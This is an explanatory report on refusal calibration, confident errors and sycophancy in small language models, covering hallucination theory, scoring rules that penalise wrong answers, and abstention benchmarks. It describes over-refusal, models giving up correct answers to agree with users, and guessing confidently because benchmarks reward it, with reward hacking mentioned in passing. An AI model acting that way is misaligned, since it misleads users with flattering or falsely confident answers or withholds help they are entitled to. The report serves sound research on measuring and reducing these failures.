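# Declining to Answer or Answering Wrongly: Refusal Calibration and Sycophancy in Small Language Models

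## What counts as a refusal, a confident error and a small model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some requests it cannot answer correctly, and others it should not answer at all. Refusal calibration is how well a model declines those requests and answers the rest. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Both problems arise when a model lacks an answer and the user has already suggested a wrong one. They are pressing for small models, which store fewer facts than large ones and often run on a phone with nothing to catch their mistakes.

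Suppose someone asks a small model for Christoph Schlingensief's occupation. (He was a German film and theatre director.) The question appears in *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Bingbing Wen, Jihan Yao and colleagues of research on when models should decline, as an example of a subject too obscure for a model to know much about. A model without the fact has roughly four replies open to it:

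- decline: "I don't know who that is."
- hedge: "I'm not certain, but he may have been a politician."
- guess: "He was a Swiss architect."
- agree, if the user has added "he was a painter, wasn't he?": "Yes, he was a painter."

The guess and the agreement are both confident errors, meaning wrong answers that show no sign of doubt. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) count an answer as confident if the model states a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They also count confident answers to questions that have no true answer as errors, which seems right because these mislead the user just as much.

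Hedges are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues' survey treats them as partial abstention, between answering and declining, but many graders use only those two categories, so one study may count a hedge as a refusal while another counts the same hedge as a wrong answer. The survey cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's trust in a system and their acceptance of its answers. This helps people when the system is wrong, but it also makes them less likely to accept correct answers.

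### Reasons to decline

A refusal is any response that declines to give what the user asked for, whatever the reason. Wen and colleagues group the reasons by where the obstacle to answering lies.

The reason for a refusal may lie in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. The query may be incomplete, like "What causes the symptoms?", or its answer may be something nobody can know, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. The model may also lack the answer to a question that has one, as with Schlingensief. Human values may be a reason to refuse above all when a reply could endanger someone's safety or privacy.

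The survey turns this into a rule. For a query $x$ and a draft reply $y$, a designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1: $a(x)$ for how answerable the query is, $c(x,y)$ for the model's confidence in the reply, and $h$ for how well the query and reply fit human values. The system declines outright if any score is 0 and answers if all three are 1. In between, a function chosen by the designer, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds, determines how much the system holds back. A request for nerve agent instructions might score 1 for answerability and 0.9 for confidence, but the system should still decline because $h$ is 0.

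It is a mistake to pool all refusals, because a model can be most confident exactly where it ought to decline, as in the nerve agent case. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a request is acceptable, or even answerable. So training that makes a model better at declining obscure questions need not change how it responds to dangerous ones, or vice versa.

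The survey uses "abstention" for every refusal, but this report separates two kinds. *Abstention* here means a refusal because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer, which covers the survey's query and model knowledge categories. *Safety refusal* means a refusal because the request seems harmful. A few cases fit neither term. For example, the survey lists "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" under human values because the question treats the model as a person. A model that declines to promise is not refusing because it lacks knowledge or to prevent harm.

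Each kind of refusal can go wrong in two ways. *Over-refusal* is declining a request the model should have answered, and *under-refusal* is answering one it should have declined. A chatbot that won't explain how to kill a computer process commits a safety over-refusal. The Swiss architect example is an abstention under-refusal.

Under-refusal due to missing knowledge persists even when the prompt lets the model say it doesn't know. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with "I don't know" as an extra option. The average error rate fell only from 40.25% to 38%. On one difficult benchmark, a Qwen model switched only 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option. The questions all had correct answers, so the experiment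 doesn't address safety refusals.

### How agreement becomes an error

Factual sycophancy is giving up a correct, checkable answer because the user or a cited authority favours a false one. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate it from opinion sycophancy, which concerns matters of taste and judgement. A model that agrees with a user who prefers Schlingensief's films to his theatre work may be flattering the user, but it isn't making a factual error, because the preference is neither true nor false.

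By this definition, the model that agreed about the painter was not, strictly speaking, factually sycophantic, because it had no correct answer to give up and took its guess from the user. To rule out such cases, De Marez and colleagues keep a question only if the model produces the right answer in at least one of 20 free attempts and also rates the true answer above the false one with no pressure in the prompt. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a looser definition that counts any change to a factual answer in response to the user's opinion. Read literally, that would include a model that drops a wrong answer because the user is right, which hardly seems like a fault.

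A single case of giving way is a *flip*: the model preferred the true answer and then chose the false one under pressure. De Marez and colleagues measure the preference as a margin,

$$S = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Pressure from the user shifts the margin, and a flip happens when the shift is large enough to push it below zero. Say a model gives the true answer 70% and the false one 30%. Its margin is about 0.85. If the user's insistence takes off 1.2, the margin falls to −0.35, the true answer drops to about 41%, and the model picks the false one. The same push against a model that started at 90% would leave the true answer at about 73%, with no flip. A model can therefore resist pressure because it held the fact firmly or because the pressure moved it little, and a bare count of flips does not separate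 these.

This is how sycophancy produces confident errors. The model would have answered a neutral question correctly, but it repeats the user's mistake instead, usually as plain agreement. Because the reply confirms what the user already believed, the user has less reason to check it. The measurement makes the model choose between two answers and doesn't let it decline, so it shows that the model's preference changed but gives little evidence of how certain a free-form reply would have sounded.

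### Counting both kinds of mistake

Many evaluations report how often a model refuses, but this number is close to useless on its own. Suppose a model should answer 60 of 100 requests and decline the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among the 60 it should answer | 12 | 22 |
| Refusals among the 40 it should decline | 30 | 20 |
| Overall refusal rate | 42% | 42% |
| Over-refusal | 20% | 37% |
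| Under-refusal | 25% | 50% |

Both models refuse 42 requests, but model A has lower rates of both over-refusal and under-refusal. The over-refusal rate is a share of the 60 requests a model should answer, and the under-refusal rate is a share of the 40 it should refuse. The overall refusal rate depends on how many requests of each sort the tester included, but these two rates don't.

Even these two rates can be misleading if the 40 prompts mix unanswerable questions with harmful requests. Suppose there are 20 of each, and model A's 30 correct refusals cover all 20 harmful requests and 10 of the unanswerable questions. Its safety under-refusal is then 0% and its abstention under-refusal 50%, although the combined rate is 25%.

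*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model attempts, and *selective accuracy* is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. If all 100 requests are questions, 40 of them unanswerable, both models have 58% coverage because each attempts 58. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. If model A answers 40 of its 58 correctly and model B answers 32, their selective accuracies are 69% and 55%. The two measures need to appear together, because a model that attempts a single easy question and gets it right has a selective accuracy of 100%.

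The survey by Wen and colleagues includes a measure called abstention recall, which divides correct refusals by all the cases where the model should have refused, including answerable questions it got wrong. Model A correctly refused 30 of the 40 unanswerable questions and answered 8 of the 60 answerable ones wrongly, so its abstention recall is 30 out of 48, or 62.5%. Subtracting this from 100% gives 37.5%, which is higher than the 25% under-refusal rate in the table because the table's rate counts only unanswerable questions. The survey's version is defensible, since a model should decline when it would otherwise answer wrongly, but it mixes gaps in knowledge with failures to decline.

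The remaining two measures concern confidence, which researchers can take from a model's written answer or from its internal probabilities. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right, a gap of 20 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

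*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal, such as confidence, ranks right answers above wrong ones. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60 and two wrong ones have 70 and 50, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

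A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it states 50% confidence every time and is right half the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. If it states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, and is right half the time, its ECE is about 47 points, but a developer can remove every error by withholding answers below 97%. AUROC is therefore more useful for deciding when to decline. Pandey and colleagues found that four small models did poorly on both measures when answering factual questions, with ECE between 54 and 70 points and AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52.

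### Where training enters

In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and picks up most of its factual knowledge. This objective does not single out questions the model should decline to answer. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at this stage.

**Instruction tuning** trains a model further on example requests paired with good replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Developers can include refusals among the examples. The survey reports that Yang and colleagues improved abstention by replacing a model's wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know" and training on the result. It also cites two groups who found that such training increased the number of mistaken refusals.

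In **preference training**, people or another model judge which of two replies is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to imitate these judgements, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and trains on the pairs themselves. If judges like replies that agree with them, training rewards agreement and so encourages sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of one preference dataset, in which matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

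**Character fine-tuning** is further training meant to change a model's manner, traits or persona rather than its skills. For example, a company might train a general chat model on conversations in the voice of a cheerful tutor. This can also change the model's facts and refusals, because the training adjusts the same system that produces them. Ordinary fine-tuning has had similar side effects. Wen and colleagues report a finding by Qi and colleagues that training on harmless, widely used datasets made safety-trained models behave less safely.

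The labels on published models do not clearly distinguish these stages. De Marez and colleagues use "instruction-tuned" for a model that has completed all of the developer's training after pretraining, which can include preference training. Of the six model families they tested, only OLMo 2 offers a separate version for each stage at the same size. For the other five, comparing the base model with the finished one cannot show which stage caused a change in sycophancy.

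### Small models and where they run

Researchers don't agree on how large a small language model can be. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models inside a mobile game, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, goes up to 12 billion and occasionally 20 billion. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person. As of 2025, they would count most models below 10 billion parameters as small. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also use 10 billion. In this report, *small language model* means an open or on-device model of up to about 10 billion parameters.

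The line is already under strain. The larger of the two on-device models that Apple introduced in 2026 has 20 billion parameters but keeps most of them in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. By storage it is too big, and by the work it does per request it is small. The cheap hosted tiers that companies sell as "mini" or "nano" raise a different difficulty, since their sizes are undisclosed and they may not be small at all. (Google's Gemini Nano, despite the name, runs on the user's device.)

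Small language models are now ordinary consumer software. Gemini Nano is on more than 140 million devices, according to *Gemma 4*, an announcement from Google's Android team (McCullough, 2026). It also runs in desktop Chrome on computers with at least 22 GB of free storage and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or 16 GB of RAM, according to Google's *The Prompt API*.

A hosted chatbot can have other systems around it. Pandey and colleagues point out that on-device models typically run without server-side moderation, a larger model to fall back on or a person in the loop, so the user sees whatever the model produces. Apple does use separate guardrail models for sensitive content, but such filters aren't designed to stop a polite, harmless but false sentence about a theatre director. Sometimes software uses the output before anyone reads it. *Less Is More* describes small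 models returning correctly formatted data with wrong values, which an app can accept without detecting the error.

The alternative is to let the small model handle requests by default and pass the uncertain ones to a large model, a design that *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* describes. In an invented example, a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its developer sets aside the 250 answers with the lowest confidence, 150 of which are wrong. If a large model takes over those 250 questions and gets 90% of them right, users see 75 wrong answers, 50 from the small model and 25 from the large one. Without the large model, the developer can only withhold the 250 answers. Users then see 50 wrong answers but lose 100 right ones, each an abstention over-refusal. This assumes that the confidence signal works. With an AUROC of 0.5, the developer would in effect be withholding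 answers at random, so the 250 would contain about 50 wrong answers and 200 right ones, and selective accuracy would stay at 80%.

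## Theory: when guessing scores better than saying "I don't know"

The best-known explanation of confident errors is statistical. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads a model to produce plausible false statements, which they call hallucinations, even if every sentence in its corpus is true. They argue that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

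"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its running example. Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, when Kalai was born, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Large models therefore have this problem too, although small models may well have more of it.

### Why accurate text still leads to errors

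The argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from an error-free corpus and half are false ones picked at random. The task is to mark each as valid or not. A language model can take this quiz without any further training: mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does badly on the quiz must also produce many false statements of its own:

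$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err$_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of the quiz the model gets wrong, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and the cut-off is $1/|E|$. The last term, $\delta$, is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the corpus that does.

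The proof is short. The classifier can make two mistakes.

- It can pass false statements. If it passes a fraction $f$ of them, each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $f$ of what the model writes.
- It can reject true statements. Suppose these make up a share $m$ of the corpus. A calibrated model then puts about $m$ of its own output below the cut-off too. True statements can fill at most $|V|/|E|$ of that space, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest must be false.

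Adding the two gives an error rate of at least $f + m$, minus the corrections. Each kind of statement makes up half the quiz, so the quiz error is $(f+m)/2$, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

For birthdays, the first correction is only about 0.5%, because each person has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. A model that gets 10% of the quiz wrong must therefore state false birthdays at a rate of at least $19.5\% - \delta$.

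Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model put too little probability above the cut-off, multiplying all those probabilities by the same factor would fit the corpus better, and training should produce that improvement. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its $\delta$ would be large because its output would not resemble the corpus. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained, since a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

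A model can learn to do well on the quiz for spelling, which follows patterns, but not for birthdays, because nothing else about a person reveals their birthday. For such arbitrary facts, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* ties the error rate to the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that concern a fact the corpus states exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

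It may seem odd that facts seen once should matter, when the model has at least seen them. They matter as an estimate of the facts it never saw. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who appear nowhere else, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of concerning someone new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the theorem builds on it. With at least 99% probability over the facts and the training sample,

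$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 18%, less $\delta$. With one million, the floor is only about 8%. The "at least 20%" is thus a limit for very large corpora.

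This bound holds for any learning method, so it applies to larger models too. A small model can do worse than the bound because it may fail to store facts that appear several times in its training data. Kalai and colleagues treat such failures separately, as errors from a poor model. Their example is a program that predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it has no way to determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, however much text it is trained on, so it is wrong at least half the time.

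### Why guessing survives grading

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so declining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

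The paper reviews ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails.

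Suppose one version of a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, while another answers 57 correctly and 8 wrongly and declines 35. The first ranks higher on accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives a real example in which the hosted mini model that scored two points higher on accuracy made almost three times as many errors as the other model.

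### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer lose $k$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)k$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. To place this break-even point at a chosen threshold $t$, set $k = t/(1-t)$.

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

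| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Chow had already analysed the mathematics of trading errors against rejections in 1970, and exams such as India's JEE have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines scores better under a high penalty and one that often guesses scores better under a low penalty, so no model is best in general. If the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds $t$ and decline otherwise. A tester can check whether a model follows this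 policy by comparing its accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking it for a confidence figure.

The *Nature* version calls these tests open-rubric evaluations because they give the model the scoring rule. It uses a different scale, on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, such as 0.75. The decision is the same as before, since a guess earns $p$ on average and so beats abstaining only when $p > t$.

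This was tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, four frontier models received the questions with different instructions about abstaining, and their replies were graded with SimpleQA's standard grading prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes the results, in which all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a program that declines every question.

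That happens whenever a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts is lower than the threshold. Its lead over constant silence is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{selective accuracy} - t).$$

A model that attempts 60% of the questions at $t = 0.75$ and gets half of those right scores 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.15 relative to declining every question. The frontier models therefore moved in the right direction but still answered too often.

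### Small models and the stated threshold

Moon gave the same rule to small models, with worse results. The main test put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one from each of three stages in four training recipes. At $t = 0.75$, all 12 scored worse than if they had declined every question. On the scale where a wrong answer loses 3 points, they lost between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question.

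Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". On a subset of 500 questions, average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. The threshold had almost no influence on abstention, which suggests that the increase did not reflect caution.

| Abstention rate | Rule only, $t$ = 0.5 | Rule only, $t$ = 0.9 | Added line, $t$ = 0.5 | Added line, $t$ = 0.9 |
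|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 5% | 90% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |

Without the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the 12 models abstain less, by 5.5 points on average. For up to 40% of its questions, one model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed belief.

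Poor self-knowledge cannot be the models' whole problem, because they barely used the probability that an answer was correct even when they were told it. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. The models did better (0.182) when the same choice came without an actual question. The test isn't perfectly clean, since two of the four recipes produced models that also gave heavy weight to their own view of the answer.

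I don't think this refutes Kalai and colleagues, who proposed scoring models with open rubrics to give developers a reason to build models that follow the rule.

Moon's models had no such training, but the result shows that adding a threshold to an existing small model's prompt does not control when it declines.

### Whether benchmarks reach the training signal

Developers don't usually train a model directly on its leaderboard position, so the claim that scoring affects behaviour needs a separate argument. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes between the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and a company's product decisions. Leaderboards clearly influence which model is released, but they influence training only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

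GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is used both as a benchmark and for training. A common method of reinforcement learning samples several replies to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of eight guesses happens to be right, training makes that guess more likely and makes the wrong guesses and any "I don't know" less likely. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which such training on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training problems involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average over 20 datasets, though they compared only two pairs of models. These findings support the claim that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to attempt a response rather than abstain, but they don't measure the effect of public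 leaderboards.

Ravikumar also addresses the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention through later training while the benchmarks stayed the same. Ravikumar conjectures that such training helps when a model recognizes its uncertainty, but may not help when it wrongly believes it knows the answer. Ravikumar says an error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, without any reform of scoring, would count against this conjecture.

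The objection looks stronger than that, partly because of figures in Ravikumar's own paper. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3%. Both are cheap hosted models whose developers faced much the same public benchmarks, so companies evidently still have a great deal of freedom over how often their models decline.

Penalties for wrong answers could still affect which model looks best. GPT-4o came second of eight models on accuracy, but sixth when Ravikumar deducted a point for each error, just below Claude 3 Haiku. With a two-point deduction, o1-preview fell from first to fifth. At either penalty, a program that never answers would top the table, which is a practical difficulty for the reform. Ravikumar therefore wants results reported at a range of penalties, alongside abstention rates. This score excludes safety refusals, since declining a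 dangerous request doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but did no experiment to separate them. They show mathematically that a model optimized for accuracy should guess, but not how much of a given model's guessing comes from this incentive.

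### Whether a small model can know its limits

OpenAI's post claims that it can be easier for a small model to identify its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate its confidence. The post adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

This is right as a claim about calibration, but calibration alone guarantees little. A model that gave every date a probability of 1 in 365 would be perfectly calibrated about birthdays without knowing any, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

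Deciding whether to answer is easier for a model with no relevant knowledge. If a model can answer only 5% of questions, answering exactly those would earn it just 0.05 points per question more than never answering. For a model that can answer half of them, the difference is 0.5 points. But small models are rarely like the one in OpenAI's example that has no Māori. When Moon forced the 12 small models to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions. Such partial knowledge is the hard case in OpenAI's example.

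Models that know very few of the answers don't reliably decline to answer, either. GPT-4o-mini attempted almost every SimpleQA question but got only 8.6% right. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and declined three quarters of the questions, so a weak model can decline often, but about four in five of its attempts were still wrong.

Moon's study provides the best evidence for the claim. It asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and used labelled examples to convert the reply's probability into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right. A separate program then applied the threshold to that estimate. At $t = 0.5$, the program answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models deciding for themselves under the added line answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. The program captured about 39% of the gain possible with perfect selection, against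 11% for the models' own decisions. So these small models had usable information about their limits but mostly didn't use it. The conversion was fragile, however. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, the program scored lower on another set at $t = 0.75$ than it would have by declining every question.

Other results count against the claim. The four small models that Pandey and colleagues tested had AUROCs close to chance. In Moon's additional tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored better at $t = 0.75$ under the plain rule than it would have by never answering. None of the 12 small models did, though the larger model may simply have learned more facts.

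A fair test would give the same questions, with a stated penalty for wrong answers, to several sizes of one model family, trained alike. Raw scores would favour the larger models because they can answer more questions correctly, so the comparison should use AUROC and the share of the possible gain each model captures. The claim would gain support if the small models matched or beat the large ones on both measures and declined nearly everything in subjects where their accuracy is close to zero. It would fail if they kept answering confidently in those subjects, or if their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the larger models' confidence did.

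### What human raters reward

Preference training adds a second incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and how reward models learn this bias from them. Training then rewards the model for sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

A rater who cannot check the facts can reward bluffing more strongly than an accuracy benchmark does. Suppose the rater gives 8 out of 10 to a confident right answer, 7 to a confident wrong one and 4 to "I don't know". A guess with no chance of being right then scores 3 points more than declining, whereas on the benchmark both score zero.

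Raters also favour agreement, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the causes of hallucination. A model that drops a right answer to please the user loses a point on an accuracy benchmark, which discourages factual sycophancy, but a rater who holds the false belief may reward the change. If the model doesn't know the answer, both incentives can favour agreement. For example, a user's suggestion with a 30% chance of being right is a better guess than the model's own at 5%. A threshold of 0.75 would rule out both guesses, but only if the penalty for errors outweighs what the model gains from pleasing its raters.

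The evidence on preference training is mixed. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon found a similar change in all four small-model recipes, with preference training raising overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points on average. Accuracy and the models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones hardly changed, which suggests that the training inflated their confidence but left it about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet scores under the stated penalty improved in all four recipes, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

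## Benchmarks of knowledge: counting wrong answers and withheld answers

A benchmark can reward "I don't know" only if it counts that reply separately from a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts them separately across 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. A system built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, with no documents or search engine. Their instructions are to give only the answer, or to say clearly that they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong.

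Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Grade | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model isn't certain without checking a source |

"Not attempted" is in practice abstention. A safety refusal would get the same grade, but questions about coal coke rarely provoke one.

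If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. It is positive only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero.

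The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. Jackson and colleagues report 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheap hosted model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. It was wrong on about 22% of all questions, so its index was about −6, higher than GPT-5's despite its lower accuracy.

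### Why total silence scores well

The older benchmark SimpleQA gives a cleaner comparison of two hosted mini models. Kalai and colleagues published the first three rows below in their post for OpenAI, and the remaining rows are calculated from them. The last column shows a hypothetical model that never answers.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
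| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | 46% | 24% | undefined |
| Index | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | 0% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model on accuracy but 47 points lower on the index. But a model that never answers scores higher than both on the index and has a hallucination rate of zero.

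For someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, a model that never answers is better than o4-mini. Still, silence is an odd thing to reward in a ranking of useful products. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a program that never answers would have come fourth. They point out that no real model behaved this way, since the one that answered least often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

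That reply is incomplete, because a model that withholds only some of its answers still gets part of the same benefit. If o4-mini withheld half its answers at random, it would get 12% right and 37.5% wrong. Its index would rise from −51 to −25.5, and its hallucination rate would fall from 99% to 43%. Its selective accuracy would stay at 24%, because random withholding removes the same share of right and wrong answers.

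Coverage and selective accuracy therefore have to appear next to the index. They also show that gpt-5-thinking-mini chose which answers to withhold better than chance. If it knew roughly as much as o4-mini, it gave up about 2 of 24 right answers to avoid 49 of 75 wrong ones. The two are different models, so that assumption may not hold, but withholding o4-mini's answers at random would not produce a selective accuracy of 46%.

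Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would then score 9 and o4-mini −13.5, while a model that never answered would score 0. The change would only lower the break-even point from one half to one third, so a model that gets less than a third of its attempted answers right would still score higher by not answering at all.

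Frontier models now score well above the silent program. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, while the best score in the 2025 paper was 4.8. The gain came even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more right (68%), but its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate near 69%. These headline figures cover only the leaders, so they don't show how small models do on the current version.

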